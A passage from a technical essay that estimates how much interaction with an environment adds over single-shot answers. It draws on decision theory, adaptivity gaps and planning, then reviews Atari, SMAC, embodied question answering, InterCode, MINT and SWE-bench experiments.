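|---|---|---|---|
| Any function | 1/4 | 1 | Facts that the description leaves open |
| One forward pass | 1/4 | 1/60 | Those facts, and all written reasoning |
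| One short reply without reasoning | 1/4 | 1/60 | The same |
| One reply after long reasoning | 1/4 | 1 | Observations |
| Best of 60 different replies, chosen by the grader | 1 | 1 | Very little when there are few possible answers |
| Open-loop plan after long reasoning | 1/4 | 1 | Observations |
| Fixed pipeline that opens every box, then reasons | 1 | 1 | The freedom to choose steps along the way |

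### Withholding only the observations

To isolate interaction, an experimenter should remove only the observations. The single-shot system should have the same model, task description and total reasoning budget as the agent. It gives one reply after long reasoning if the task ends in a text, or writes an open-loop plan if the task ends in a changed environment. These are two formats of one class, which seems the best choice for g. This choice also fits how Kim and colleagues treat GSM8K and SWE-bench.

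Some of the other options still have merit. One forward pass fits the literal wording, and it is the only restricted class here for which theorists have calculated the maximum on some tasks. But that maximum mostly reflects how much a task depends on step-by-step reasoning. The unrestricted function suits a benchmark designer who wants a label that won't change with the next model and only needs to know whether the description leaves out a necessary fact. A company deciding whether to build an agent would learn more from a comparison with a fixed pipeline, which is usually the cheaper alternative.

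Results for the recommended class hold only for particular models at a particular date, so benchmark developers would have to state both and repeat the measurement. A trained model may also contain part of the lookup table if it saw the benchmark's answers during training. Using problems written after the model's training ended would reduce that risk.

Tools that only calculate are a borderline case. A calculator's output is an observation, but the task description already determines what it will be. With a matched reasoning budget, the calculator provides an advantage of interaction only to the extent that the model cannot do the calculations itself. That advantage might have been large for the 2021 model and would be close to zero for a current one.

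## What interaction can add

Interaction can raise the best achievable score above that of the best single answer by saving the agent work, as a calculator does, by revealing a fact the agent could not have worked out, such as what is in a closed box, or by letting it respond to events during the task. The inequality does not distinguish between these gains, but a benchmark designer would deal with each differently. A larger reasoning budget could replace the calculator, and a fuller task description could include the hidden fact, but neither could provide the result of a coin toss that hasn't happened yet.

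### Facts hidden at the start

An agent facing four closed boxes gains because it sees where the prize is before it names a box. Decision theorists call the worth of such a look the value of information. Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, reprint the 1966 paper in which Ronald Howard explained how to calculate it. Write z for what the decision-maker learns, a for the chosen action and u for the payoff. Then

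$$V = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}(u \mid a, z)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}(u \mid a)$$

The first term is the average payoff of someone who learns z before choosing an action. The second is the best average payoff of someone who must choose without knowing z. When the interaction is one observation followed by an answer, V equals A − B, the numerator in the inequality.

Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. With his figures scaled to give whole numbers, the company's cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $96 million, and the lowest rival bid anything from $0 to $192 million. With no further information, the best bid is $120 million. It wins three times in eight and earns $72 million on average when it does, so the expected profit is $27 million. If the company knew the lowest rival bid, it could bid just below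 that amount whenever the amount exceeded the company's expected cost, for an expected profit of $54 million. Knowing its exact cost instead would raise the expected profit only to $28 million.

On Kim and colleagues' scale, these relative advantages are 0.5 and about 0.04. The rival bid's range is only twice as wide as the cost's, but knowing the bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, because the company can use it to decide whether to win the contract. Likewise, an agent can learn a lot about a folder of code and gain nothing if what it learns doesn't change the patch.

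Knowing both figures would raise the expected profit to $56 million. The pair is therefore worth $29 million, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, $27 million and $1 million. For the same reason, an experimenter can't find the total gain from an agent's tools by measuring the gain from each tool separately and adding the results.

Howard also used the value of perfect knowledge, or "clairvoyance", as an upper limit on the value of any real investigation. A similar limit applies to the boxes and to other tasks that end in an answer. Suppose the best single answer would score C if the task description included all the hidden facts. An agent that has to find those facts itself cannot score more than C, so the relative advantage is at most 1 − B/C.

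### Events still to come

Suppose someone flips a fair coin three times, and after each flip an agent sees the result and must choose the matching side. It succeeds only if all three choices match. An agent that reacts to each flip scores 1. A plan written before the first flip succeeds with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, so the relative advantage is 7/8. The agent always sees the full current state, so this gain doesn't come from partial observability.

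The gain depends on the scoring and the coin's bias. If the grader gives a third of a mark for each match, the fixed plan averages 0.5 and the relative advantage falls to 0.5. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time and the scoring is all-or-nothing, the plan "heads, heads, heads" succeeds with probability 0.729, and the relative advantage is about 0.27. If a simulator replayed the same stored flips in every run, the flips would be a hidden fact, because the designer could print them in the task description.

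The adaptivity gap measures how much a policy can gain by reacting to what it observes. It is the worst-case ratio of the best adaptive policy's value to the best non-adaptive policy's value. *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem* (Dean, Goemans and Vondrák, 2008) studies this gap for a knapsack of fixed capacity and items of known value, where each item's exact size is learned only when it is packed. Packing stops at the first item that doesn't fit, and a non-adaptive policy is an order of items chosen in advance.

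In one of their examples, the capacity is 1 and there are three items, each worth 1. Item 1 takes up 0.2 or 0.6, with equal chances. Item 2 always takes up 0.8, and item 3 takes up 0.4 or 0.9, with equal chances. The best fixed order fits 1.5 items on average. An adaptive policy starts with item 1. If item 1 takes up 0.2, the policy adds item 2, which exactly fills the remaining space. If item 1 takes up 0.6, the policy tries item 3, which has an even chance of fitting. This policy averages 1.75 items, so the ratio of its average to that of the best fixed order is 7/6.

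This ratio corresponds to a relative advantage of 1/7, or about 0.14. Dean and colleagues prove that the gap for the whole problem is at most 4, so the relative advantage of reacting over the best fixed order is at most 0.75. *Stochastic Knapsack* raised the best lower bound on the gap to about 1.37, which corresponds to a relative advantage of 0.27. Some instances of this problem would therefore count as agentic with a threshold of 0.25, but none would with a threshold of 0.75.

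In a riskier version of the problem, an overflow loses everything already in the knapsack, just as a robot collecting samples on a limited battery might lose them all if the battery runs out. This version more closely resembles the situation of an agent that can't undo its mistakes. According to *Stochastic Knapsack*, its gap is between 2 and 8.47, so the largest relative advantage is between 0.50 and 0.88. These bounds suggest that reacting may be worth more when an error loses everything, but they don't prove it, because the ranges for the two versions overlap.

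The same paper shows that in the risky version, one look at the remaining space can multiply the value of the best fixed plan by at most 1.69, a relative advantage of 0.41. Since the full gap is at least 2, further looks must sometimes multiply the value by at least another 2/1.69, or about 1.18. The coin game's full ratio of 8 also splits into factors. Seeing only the first flip doubles the chance of success from 1/8 to 1/4, and seeing the other two multiplies it by four.

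Comparison with a clairvoyant, who knows every item's size in advance, can greatly overstate what interaction adds in such problems. Dean and colleagues describe n items, each worth 1, that take up either no space or slightly more than the whole knapsack, with equal chances. A clairvoyant would pack only the items that take up no space, about n/2 of them. Without that knowledge, no policy can pack more than one item on average, because an item's size becomes known only when it is packed and the first large item ends the attempt. Interaction adds nothing here despite the large gap to the clairvoyant, because the items are indistinguishable beforehand and every fixed order does as well as the best adaptive policy.

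### Plans that act without looking

A fixed packing order acts in the world, while g only returns an answer. This difference can change how a task is classified. *Conformant Graphplan* (Smith and Weld, 1998) describes a well-known puzzle from automated planning in which one of two packages contains a bomb, and dunking a package in a toilet disarms any bomb inside it. If g has to name one package to dunk, it succeeds half the time. An agent that can look inside first always succeeds, so the relative advantage is 0.5. But a plan that dunks both packages also always succeeds, without anyone learning where the bomb was, so the relative advantage measured against that plan is zero.

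Dunking both packages is a conformant plan, a fixed list of actions that reaches the goal in every possible situation. A contingent plan has different actions for different observations. Smith and Weld point out that conformant plans are often the practical choice. For example, it may be hard to tell whether an instrument is sterile but easy to sterilise it. A hidden fact therefore doesn't guarantee that interaction is useful. In another version of the puzzle, the first dunking clogs the toilet, so no conformant plan exists and the best fixed plan works half the time. The relative advantage of an agent that can look first is again 0.5.

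*Bounded Branching and Modalities in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Bonet, 2006) treats conformance as a property of plans, not of problems. The distinction between conformant and contingent plans therefore applies even when the agent can see everything. The coin game, for example, has a contingent plan but no conformant one. Bonet also counts the points at which a plan may branch. A conformant plan has none. One can also ask whether a task can be solved with at most one branch point, or at most two, much as one counts looks in the knapsack problem.

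Some fixed plans gather information. In Mastermind, a player tries to identify a secret row of colours and learns after each guess how many colours are right and how many are in the right place. In the static version, the player has to submit all the guesses before seeing any replies. For three positions and three colours, Bonet gives a list of three guesses that always identifies the code. Without replies, a player would have a 1 in 27 chance of being right. The player therefore needs the replies to identify the code, but not to choose the next guess. A fully adaptive player has a relative advantage of 26/27 over a single answer and zero over the fixed list. Kim and colleagues write of "adaptive interaction", which suggests a comparison with the fixed list, but their g implies a comparison with a single answer.

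Conformant planning in this form is stricter than a success rate because the plan must be certain to work. A plan that works 95% of the time isn't conformant, even if interaction could add little to it. Smith and Weld's planner ignores how likely each situation is, although some earlier planners used probabilities.

A fixed plan is not always possible. Dean and colleagues restrict the adaptivity gap to problems for which non-adaptive solutions make sense, which excludes those where a valid result requires a reaction, such as buying extra bins after the goods turn out larger than expected. An office agent might have to cancel a booking using a reference number that appears only in the customer's record. A fixed list of commands could contain that number only by luck, so the relative advantage is close to 1 even if the rest of the task is trivial.

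### A puzzle that only takes more steps

These theories leave out the computation needed to reach a decision. Howard's company finds its best bid without any computing effort, and Dean and colleagues define their gap over all policies, including any that nobody could compute. By their standard, interaction adds nothing to a puzzle whose description contains everything needed to solve it, though a real solver may still benefit from working over several turns.

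In a small version of the cup puzzle, a ball starts under the first of four cups. The solver reads a description of twelve swaps and must say where the ball ends up. A weak solver can follow only four swaps before it has to write something down. If it must answer immediately, it has to guess the effect of the last eight swaps, and if the swaps are well mixed, it is right a quarter of the time. If it can take three turns and note the ball's position after each, it is always right. The relative advantage is 0.75, the same as for four boxes. The advantage disappears if the solver can write out its reasoning before it answers.

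The table compares success rates on the small examples. The fixed plans may come after long reasoning, and the agent in the last row can look inside the packages.

| Task | One short reply | One reply after long reasoning | Best fixed plan | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a prize in one of four boxes | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Match three coin flips | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Follow twelve swaps | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
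| Disarm a bomb in one of two packages | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

An experimenter could also test for the third kind of gain by replacing every observation with just "OK". The agent solving the cup puzzle would do as well as before if it could still read its own notes, but the success rate of the agent searching for the prize would fall to 1/4.

### Equal token budgets

Agents usually write many more tokens than single-shot systems, so they may gain from extra computation even on tasks where they also learn something. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) offers a simple model of how accuracy depends on the token limit alone, with no interaction. If b is the limit, then

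accuracy = p × φ(b),

where p is the accuracy with unlimited room and φ(b) rises from 0 towards 1 as the limit grows. One can read φ(b) as the probability that a solution fits within b tokens. Suppose the limit for single answers equals the median length of a solution, so that φ(b) is 1/2, while the agent has so much room that its φ is practically 1. Even if its observations were useless, the agent would score twice as much, for a relative advantage of 0.5.

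Budgets in recent agent tests are large enough for this to matter. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) describes an evaluation with 107 tasks, five runs of each, and a budget of 50 million tokens per run. In such evaluations, each doubling of the serial token budget, which is the number of tokens the agent may spend one after another in a single attempt, adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling added four points, an agent with sixteen times its competitor's budget would be 16 points ahead because of the budget alone. These curves can't be used to subtract the effect of thinking, though, because an agent that runs for longer usually sees more as well.

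Giving two systems the same total number of tokens does not make the comparison fair if one uses them in a single long attempt and the other in many short ones. Jorgensen and colleagues found that serial and parallel token use have different effects. There is no standard correction. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the gain from a larger budget and the response to feedback between repeated submissions both vary sharply between benchmarks. An experimenter would have to measure the effect on each benchmark.

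Scoring a single answer produced with the agent's full budget separates much of the effect of extra computation from the effect of observation. Suppose a single answer scores 0.2 with a normal budget and an agent scores 0.8, a relative advantage of 0.75. If a single answer scores 0.5 with the agent's full budget, extra computation accounts for half of the 0.6-point gain, and the relative advantage at equal budgets is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.8, or 0.375. Kim and colleagues matched budgets when they compared teams with lone agents, but their inequality does not require equal budgets for π and g.

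Even equal budgets don't completely separate the two, because observing can reduce how much thinking a task requires. A fixed plan has to allow for every way events could unfold, while an agent that can see the current state only has to choose a good action for that state. Bonet cites theoretical results consistent with this. When everything is visible, deciding whether a contingent plan exists is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Deciding whether a conformant plan exists is among the hardest solvable with exponential memory, a class theorists generally believe to be harder. A single-shot system given the agent's budget might therefore fail because it used up that budget, even if it had all the facts it needed. The experimenter can check this by raising the single-shot system's budget until its score stops improving.

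Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, traced such curves for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks. They compared four ways of spending the same number of tokens:

- long reasoning before a single answer;
- many separate attempts, from which the actual grading tests picked a winner;
- a single agent that revised its program after seeing test results;
- a pair of roles, in which one wrote the program and the other turned the test results into a list of faults.

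Both methods without feedback levelled off as the budget grew. Making many separate attempts solved no more than 86.7% of the tasks (13 of 15), even though the winner was chosen using the tests. Both methods with feedback kept improving, and the pair of roles reached 100% in all three repetitions. Its relative advantage over the separate attempts, which are a generous baseline, is about 0.13.

Li and Shi explain the result by arguing that more reasoning only rearranges what the model and the prompt already contain, while a test result adds new information. This argument is only partly convincing for programs, because the model could in principle have traced its own code and predicted the failed test. They acknowledge that the theorem behind their argument limits information, not the quality of the result. The tests that guided the revisions also determined the score, so the systems with feedback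 could learn what the grader was checking. But extra turns alone do not seem to explain the gain, because revisions brought no benefit when the feedback came from a linter, a tool that checks how code is written without running it.

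## Experiments comparing interactive and non-interactive systems

Researchers have compared interactive and non-interactive systems on video games, questions about houses, database queries and software repairs. These experiments only estimate the relative advantage, 1 − B/A, where A and B are the best possible scores with and without interaction. The tested systems' corresponding scores, a and b, can fall short of A and B, so the estimate, 1 − b/a, can be too low or too high.

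A single measurement can still settle something. If full marks are 1, A cannot exceed 1, and, sampling error aside, B is at least b, so

$$1 - \frac{B}{A} \le 1 - b$$

These experiments are most informative when the non-interactive system does well. A non-interactive system that succeeds 70% of the time limits the relative advantage to 0.3, even for agents that nobody has built yet, provided that the system belongs to the permitted class of g and the grader gives marks only for solved tasks. A non-interactive system that fails sets no such limit, because a better one might succeed. A high-scoring agent does not prove that interaction is necessary either, unless there is a separate reason why single answers must do badly, as there is for the prize in one of n boxes.

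### Memorised moves in Atari games

Atari games are a rare case in which the true relative advantage of interaction is certain. The Arcade Learning Environment lets AI systems play dozens of games written for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The console had no source of randomness, and the original software started each game in the same state, so the same joystick movements always produced the same result. Anyone could record the best player's moves and replay them for the same score. The true relative advantage over an open-loop plan was therefore zero in every game.

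In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested a program called the Brute that exploits this. It stores the games it has played as a branching tree, follows the best path found so far, and occasionally makes a random move in search of a better one. They compared it with DQN and Sarsa(λ), which both learn to react to the screen. DQN uses a neural network, while Sarsa(λ) is a simpler method that they used with visual features researchers designed by hand. Each program played for 50 million frames, and its score is the average over its last 100 games.

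The researchers then repeated the test with "sticky actions". At every step, the environment has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the player's new command, so a command takes effect within two steps 94% of the time. These delays disrupt the timing of a memorised sequence, while a player who watches the screen can adjust for them. In the table, the learner is whichever of the two learning programs scored higher, and the last column under each condition is the relative advantage calculated from the two scores.

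| Game | Brute, original | Learner, original | Relative advantage | Brute, sticky | Learner, sticky | Relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 4,173 | −0.66 | 308 | 3,411 | 0.91 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 4,687 | 0.76 | 428 | 4,552 | 0.91 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 32.2 | 0.97 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 1.00 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 1,397 | 0.56 | 81 | 1,431 | 0.94 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 723 | −0.98 | 148 | 687 | 0.78 |

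The true value is zero for all five original games, but the measured values range from −0.98 to 0.97. On Freeway, DQN's score is almost thirty times the Brute's, but a recording of one of DQN's games would have been an open-loop plan with the same score. The Brute had not found such a plan. On Asterix and Space Invaders, the error is in the opposite direction because the learners were still far from the best possible play. Machado and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation, under different rules, in which the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

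Sticky actions lowered the Brute's scores sharply and the learners' scores much less. DQN's average fell by 11% on Asterix and rose slightly on Seaquest and Space Invaders. The high values on the right of the table are still not reliable estimates, partly because the Brute is no longer a pure open-loop plan in this version. Its tree records observations as well as actions, and it probably fails because the random repeats keep producing situations that are not in the tree.

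Machado and colleagues considered simpler remedies, such as making the player wait a random number of frames at the start, but rejected them because the game is deterministic from then on and programs like the Brute still do well. If the task description reveals which start has occurred, one stored sequence of moves per start is again as good as any policy. Sticky actions introduce a new chance event at every step, which no description could list in advance. Replacing some of the player's moves with random ones would also add chance throughout the game, but in a game like Q\*bert a single random move can send a careful player off the edge. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for this kind of research, followed their recommendation and turned sticky actions on by default.

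### Winning battles by timetable

A similar problem affected the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a popular test of cooperation between AI agents. In each of its 14 scenarios, a small army fights another run by the game's built-in AI, and each unit in the first army has its own controller with a limited field of view. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained closed-loop and open-loop controllers with two standard learning algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX. The closed-loop controllers saw the usual information about nearby units. The open-loop controllers knew only which unit they controlled and how many time steps had passed, so they could learn only which moves to make at each time step.

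With MAPPO, the timetables did as well as the closed-loop controllers in several scenarios, which gives a relative advantage of about zero. In others, including one where 27 units face 30, the closed-loop controllers were clearly better, but the timetables still won often. In a scenario with 2 units against 64, MAPPO failed to learn a useful timetable, while its closed-loop controller succeeded. The MAPPO results alone would give a relative advantage close to 1, but QMIX found a timetable that did well. Neither algorithm found a good timetable in four of the 14 scenarios, but a third algorithm might have, so the relative advantage calculated for those scenarios could also be too high.

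Timetables worked because each scenario always started with the same units in the same positions, and the battles then varied little. Ellis and colleagues confirmed this in a second way. QMIX learns to estimate how much reward lies ahead, and they tried to predict its estimates from the time step alone. The typical error was 5–10% of the average estimate for most of a battle, so the positions and health of the units added little information beyond the time step.

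Their replacement, SMACv2, randomizes the units and starting positions in every battle and gives each type of unit its real sight and attack range. The open-loop controllers could not learn a good policy on any of the new maps, even where closed-loop ones won often. Failure to learn is weak evidence by itself, but there is reason to expect it here, because a fixed timetable of actions cannot depend on which unit the controller will get or where it will start. The test doesn't show how much of the closed-loop controllers' advantage comes from seeing the line-up at the start and how much comes from reacting to later events. A single-shot system given the line-up in its task description would have had a better chance than these open-loop controllers.

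A harder variant directly tests the value of seeing enemies that a teammate spotted first. Six agents face five enemies, and only the agent that first spots an enemy is certain to see it. Ellis and colleagues found that the agents struggle to win even a modest share of battles when teammates can never see that enemy, but come close to solving some of the maps when everyone can see every enemy in range.

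*Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) points out that SMACv2 does not support the original maps, so it is hard to say how much the random line-ups alone changed on a given map. The original test has also stayed in use, and *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments on both versions. A high win rate on an original map may still reflect little more than a good fixed sequence of actions.

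### Answering without looking

In embodied question answering, an agent starts at a random place in a simulated house and receives a question such as "What color is the car?" It is supposed to find the object and look at it before answering. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) tests systems that receive only the question. The main one converts each word into a list of numbers, averages the lists and feeds the result to a simple classifier trained on 7,190 questions with their answers. *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019), which proposes a better navigating agent, reports 50.3% accuracy for this question-only system on the 933 test questions.

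The best navigating agent of 2018 answered 53.6% of questions correctly when it started ten steps from the object, 46.2% from thirty steps and 44.3% from fifty. Its relative advantages over a system that never saw the house were 0.06, −0.09 and −0.14. The agents of 2019 raised the figures for thirty and fifty steps to −0.03, still slightly worse than the system that never saw the house.

The blindfolded system did more than repeat the most common answer overall, which would have scored 17.2%. All but six test questions also appeared in the training set, where some answers to a given question were much more common than others. A system that looked up the most similar training question and returned its most common answer scored 48.5%.

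The measured values here are almost certainly too low. An agent that walked to the car and recognised its colour would be right nearly every time, so A is probably close to 1. If 50.3% is near the best score possible from the question alone, the true relative advantage is close to 0.5 and cannot be higher. The agents of the time were bad at recognising what they saw as well as at navigating. Even when given the last five images from a perfect route to the object, a recognition model got only 56.5% right, a relative advantage of 0.11.

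*Revisiting EmbodiedQA* argues that evaluators should report navigation alongside accuracy. The blindfolded system gets no nearer to the object, whereas the best agent of 2019, starting 11 metres away, finished about 3.4 metres closer on average. One earlier agent answered a question correctly while far from the object, presumably also by guessing from the question. Reporting both measures exposes such cases, though it doesn't change B. To get a larger relative advantage, a benchmark designer has to make the answers harder to guess from the questions.

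### One turn or several

Experiments with language models come closer to the comparison Kim and colleagues had in mind, because the same model can work with or without interaction. *InterCode* (2023) includes 1,034 questions about 20 databases, such as how many countries each continent has. The model answers each one by writing a query in SQL, the standard database language. In one condition, the grader scores its first query. In the other, the model sees the result or error message after each query and can try again, up to ten times. A second set of 200 tasks uses Bash, a command language for working with files.

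*MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) drew on eight existing tests of reasoning, programming and household tasks. The models could run Python programs and propose up to two answers. After the first answer, they were told only whether it was wrong. The researchers ran each model from scratch at each limit from one to five turns. The table uses the scores at one turn and at the highest limit.

| Test | Model | One turn | Up to ten or five turns | Relative advantage |
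|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode, SQL | GPT-4 | 9.1% | 73.7% | 0.88 |
| InterCode, SQL | GPT-3.5 | 10.5% | 47.3% | 0.78 |
| InterCode, SQL | StarChat-16B | 8.9% | 9.7% | 0.08 |
| InterCode, SQL with table names supplied | GPT-3.5 | 67.9% | 72.8% | 0.07 |
| InterCode, Bash | GPT-4 | 34.0% | 48.5% | 0.30 |
| InterCode, Bash | GPT-3.5 | 34.5% | 46.5% | 0.26 |
| MINT | GPT-3.5 | 2.7% | 36.2% | 0.93 |
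| MINT | Claude Instant 1 | 12.1% | 45.9% | 0.74 |
| MINT | Claude 2 | 26.4% | 39.9% | 0.34 |

On the database questions, GPT-4 scored much higher with interaction, while StarChat, a small open model, barely improved. The best scores among all seven models were 11.5% in one turn and 73.7%, by GPT-4, in up to ten turns, which gives a relative advantage of 0.84.

Most of this gain comes from learning the names of the tables and columns. The question doesn't give them, so a model that answers at once has to guess. In one attempt, a GPT-3.5 agent queried a table called "continent", received an error because no such table existed, and then asked for a list of tables. About 60% of second-turn actions were requests of this kind. When the experimenters added the names to the question, GPT-3.5's one-turn score rose from 10.5% to 67.9% and its relative advantage fell from 0.78 to 0.07. With the names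 given, the true relative advantage can be at most 0.32, because a single reply already scores 67.9%.

This is probably the clearest measurement of how much a hidden fact contributes. GPT-3.5 also did much better with the names and one turn than with ten turns and no names, which suggests that it was not very good at finding out what it needed to know. Interaction still added 4.9 points when the names were available. Some of that gain came from inspecting actual records and correcting mistakes, and some may have come from the way the attempts ended.

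InterCode's ten-turn condition stops as soon as the grader awards full marks. The agent never has to recognise a correct answer, so it gets some of the benefit of letting the grader choose among many replies. *InterCode* also reports results for ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes a thought before each action and decides when to finish. With ReAct, GPT-3.5 did even better on the database questions, scoring 58.7% for a relative advantage of 0.82. On the Bash tasks it fell to 20.5%, well below its one-turn score, and the relative advantage went from 0.26 to −0.68. The prompts also differ, so the stopping rule may not fully explain these results. But a researcher could report that interaction helps or hurts on the same 200 Bash tasks, depending on which agent they ran.

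MINT's high values have another cause, the way its tasks were selected. Wang and colleagues wanted tasks that require several turns, so they ran GPT-3.5 on the candidates and discarded those it finished within two. GPT-3.5's one-turn score on the remaining tasks was therefore bound to be very low. The final set of 586 tasks, chosen from 29,307, includes 48 from GSM8K, 76 from MMLU and 45 from HumanEval, three benchmarks that Kim and colleagues class as non-agentic. Almost any static test could be made to look agentic by keeping only the questions that a particular model gets wrong at first.

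Claude 2 was not the model used for the filtering, so its relative advantage of 0.34 is probably less distorted. A high relative advantage can also come from a small gain. In the same table from Wang and colleagues, Vicuna-13B, a small open model, solved none of the tasks in one turn and 8.4% in five, for a relative advantage of 1, while GPT-3.5 gained 33.5 points but has a lower relative advantage. Some models in the study also failed to write their answers in the required format, which can produce a near-zero score for reasons unrelated to interaction.

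The study does give some reason to think that interactive tests measure a different ability than single-turn tests do. Claude 2 was more than twice as successful as Claude Instant 1 in a single turn, but Claude Instant 1 did better from three turns onwards, so choosing between them on single-turn results would have meant choosing the worse agent for these tasks.

### A whole project in one prompt

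Software repair is the most relevant case because Kim and colleagues use SWE-bench as their example of a task that needs interaction today. In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) argue that SWE-bench does not inherently require exploration, since all the files exist at the start and an experimenter can show them to the model. They tested this on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified with two versions of Google's Gemini that accept one to two million tokens of input.

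Only 21% of the problems had a project that fit into two million tokens unmodified. Removing comments, tests and other material raised this to 85%. For the rest, the model ranked the files by relevance using their names and the problem report, and the experimenters included as many as would fit. This kept the files that needed changing in 98.8% of cases. The model then restated the relevant code, reasoned step by step and wrote its patch in one reply.

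The comparison systems were CodeAct, an interactive agent with up to 60 rounds of action and observation, and Agentless, a fixed pipeline that locates the fault, writes repairs and checks them. In the table, the same model writes the patch in each row, and the relative advantages measure CodeAct against the two alternatives.

| Model writing the patch | CodeAct agent | Project in the prompt | Relative advantage | Fixed pipeline | Relative advantage |
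|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.8% | 38.0% | −1.02 | 32.0% | −0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 50.8% | −0.09 | 47.8% | −0.03 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.0% | 48.6% | 0.16 | 45.2% | 0.22 |

Claude could not take in a whole project, so for its row Gemini 1.5 Pro chose six files and Claude saw only those. The interactive agent was best with Claude and worst with both versions of Gemini. Its very low score with Gemini 1.5 Pro reflects the agent more than the task. Designers tune scaffolds to particular models, and the fixed pipeline also scored only 11% with Gemini 1.5 Pro until Jiang and colleagues adapted it, which raised its score to 32%. They did not adapt CodeAct's design in this way.

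The single-prompt scores reflect some feedback from the environment, because the system generated eight patches for each problem, ran tests on them and then took a majority vote. Jiang and colleagues also ran 100 randomly chosen problems without this selection, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still solved 51%. When the task description includes the code, the relative advantage on SWE-bench Verified is therefore at most about 0.49, or perhaps 0.6 allowing for the small sample. A threshold of 0.7 would have excluded the benchmark from the agentic category in 2025, but a threshold of 0.1 might not have.

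The single-prompt system could probably have done better, which would lower the limit further. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 32% of the 100 problems when the files to be changed came first in a million-token prompt and 26% when they came last, so it was evidently failing to use some of the material.

Reasoning made a much larger difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 9% of the 100 problems without the instruction to reason step by step and 32% with it. The agent solved 18.8%, so its relative advantage is 0.52 against the first figure and −0.70 against the second. Choosing between a short reply and a reply after long reasoning is therefore enough to change the sign of the relative advantage on a benchmark that people use.

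These results are in tension with Kim and colleagues' claim that base models perform poorly on their benchmarks in single-shot mode. Kim and colleagues' single agents averaged 52.2% on 20 of the same problems, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro with a single prompt. They could reply that a single-shot system should receive only the problem report. Without the files, the score would probably be much lower, and SWE-bench would resemble the database questions without table names. Agents have since reached more than 80% on SWE-bench Verified. Comparing that figure with the 50.8% from 2025 would give about 0.36 or a little more, but the newer models' single replies may have improved just as much.

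### What models already remember

A model can also succeed in a single reply from memory. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much newer models, including GPT-5.1, could recall about SWE-bench Verified before seeing any files. Human experts split each problem report into pieces and revealed them one at a time, from the general to the specific. After each piece, they checked whether the model's output contained details of the project or the repair that they had not yet revealed.

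Every model showed clear evidence of such recall on more than 65% of the problems, and recalled parts of the actual patch or the tests on more than 18%. These percentages can't be used as b because they don't measure success. A model may remember one changed line and still write a patch that fails. But they make it likely that some single replies succeeded because the model was trained on the same projects.

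The problem reports can also reveal answers. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study by Aleithan and colleagues of 251 patches that a GPT-4 agent wrote for SWE-bench. In about a third of these cases, the report contained the complete solution, though the proportion may differ for the benchmark as a whole. When the report contains the solution, interaction can help the agent find the right file but not decide what to write.

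Chen and colleagues then disguised the projects. They reworded the reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near each fault without changing its behavior. A class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. The original tests confirmed that reordering and rewriting the code had neither repaired the fault nor broken anything else. The agents' success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming had the largest effect of any single change. The agents also took more actions, and more than 80% of the extra actions were for exploring the project.

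To check whether disguising a project simply makes it harder to understand, the researchers applied the same changes to problems that had appeared after the models' release. The agents needed more effort on these problems but solved as many as before, so lost familiarity better explains the drop on the older problems.

Memory therefore raises the scores of both agents and single replies, and it could increase or reduce the relative advantage. It probably helps single replies more, because an agent that doesn't recognise a project can still search it. If so, disguising the projects would increase the measured advantage. Running the same model with and without interaction on both the original and disguised projects would test this. Kim and colleagues allow for memorised knowledge by comparing designs within each family of models. This is reasonable for comparing teams with single agents, but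 it doesn't show how much of a single reply's success comes from memory.

### What the comparisons held equal

None of the experiments with language models withholds only the observations while keeping the model, the task description and the reasoning budget the same.

| Experiment | What the non-interactive system produced | Same model or algorithm | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | A sequence of moves found by trial and error | No | Equal frames of play |
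| SMAC | A timetable of moves for each unit | Yes | One action per unit and time step for both |
| Embodied question answering | One answer from the question alone | No | Not matched |
| InterCode | One command | Yes | Up to ten times as many replies for the agent |
| MINT | One reply | Yes | Up to five times as many turns for the agent |
| SWE-bench Verified, with the project in the prompt | A patch chosen from eight replies | Yes, but a second model chose the files for Claude | About three times the agent's cost for the single-prompt system |

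SMAC comes closest, because the two kinds of controller differ mainly in what they can observe. InterCode and MINT give the agent more computation as well as more information, so their values partly reflect the extra computation. The software experiment has the opposite imbalance, because a single-prompt attempt cost $2.60 on average and a CodeAct attempt $0.87. The difference comes mostly from the expense of processing an entire project in a single prompt. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the single-prompt cost would fall to about $0.73 for repeated questions about the same code if the provider stored the processed text.

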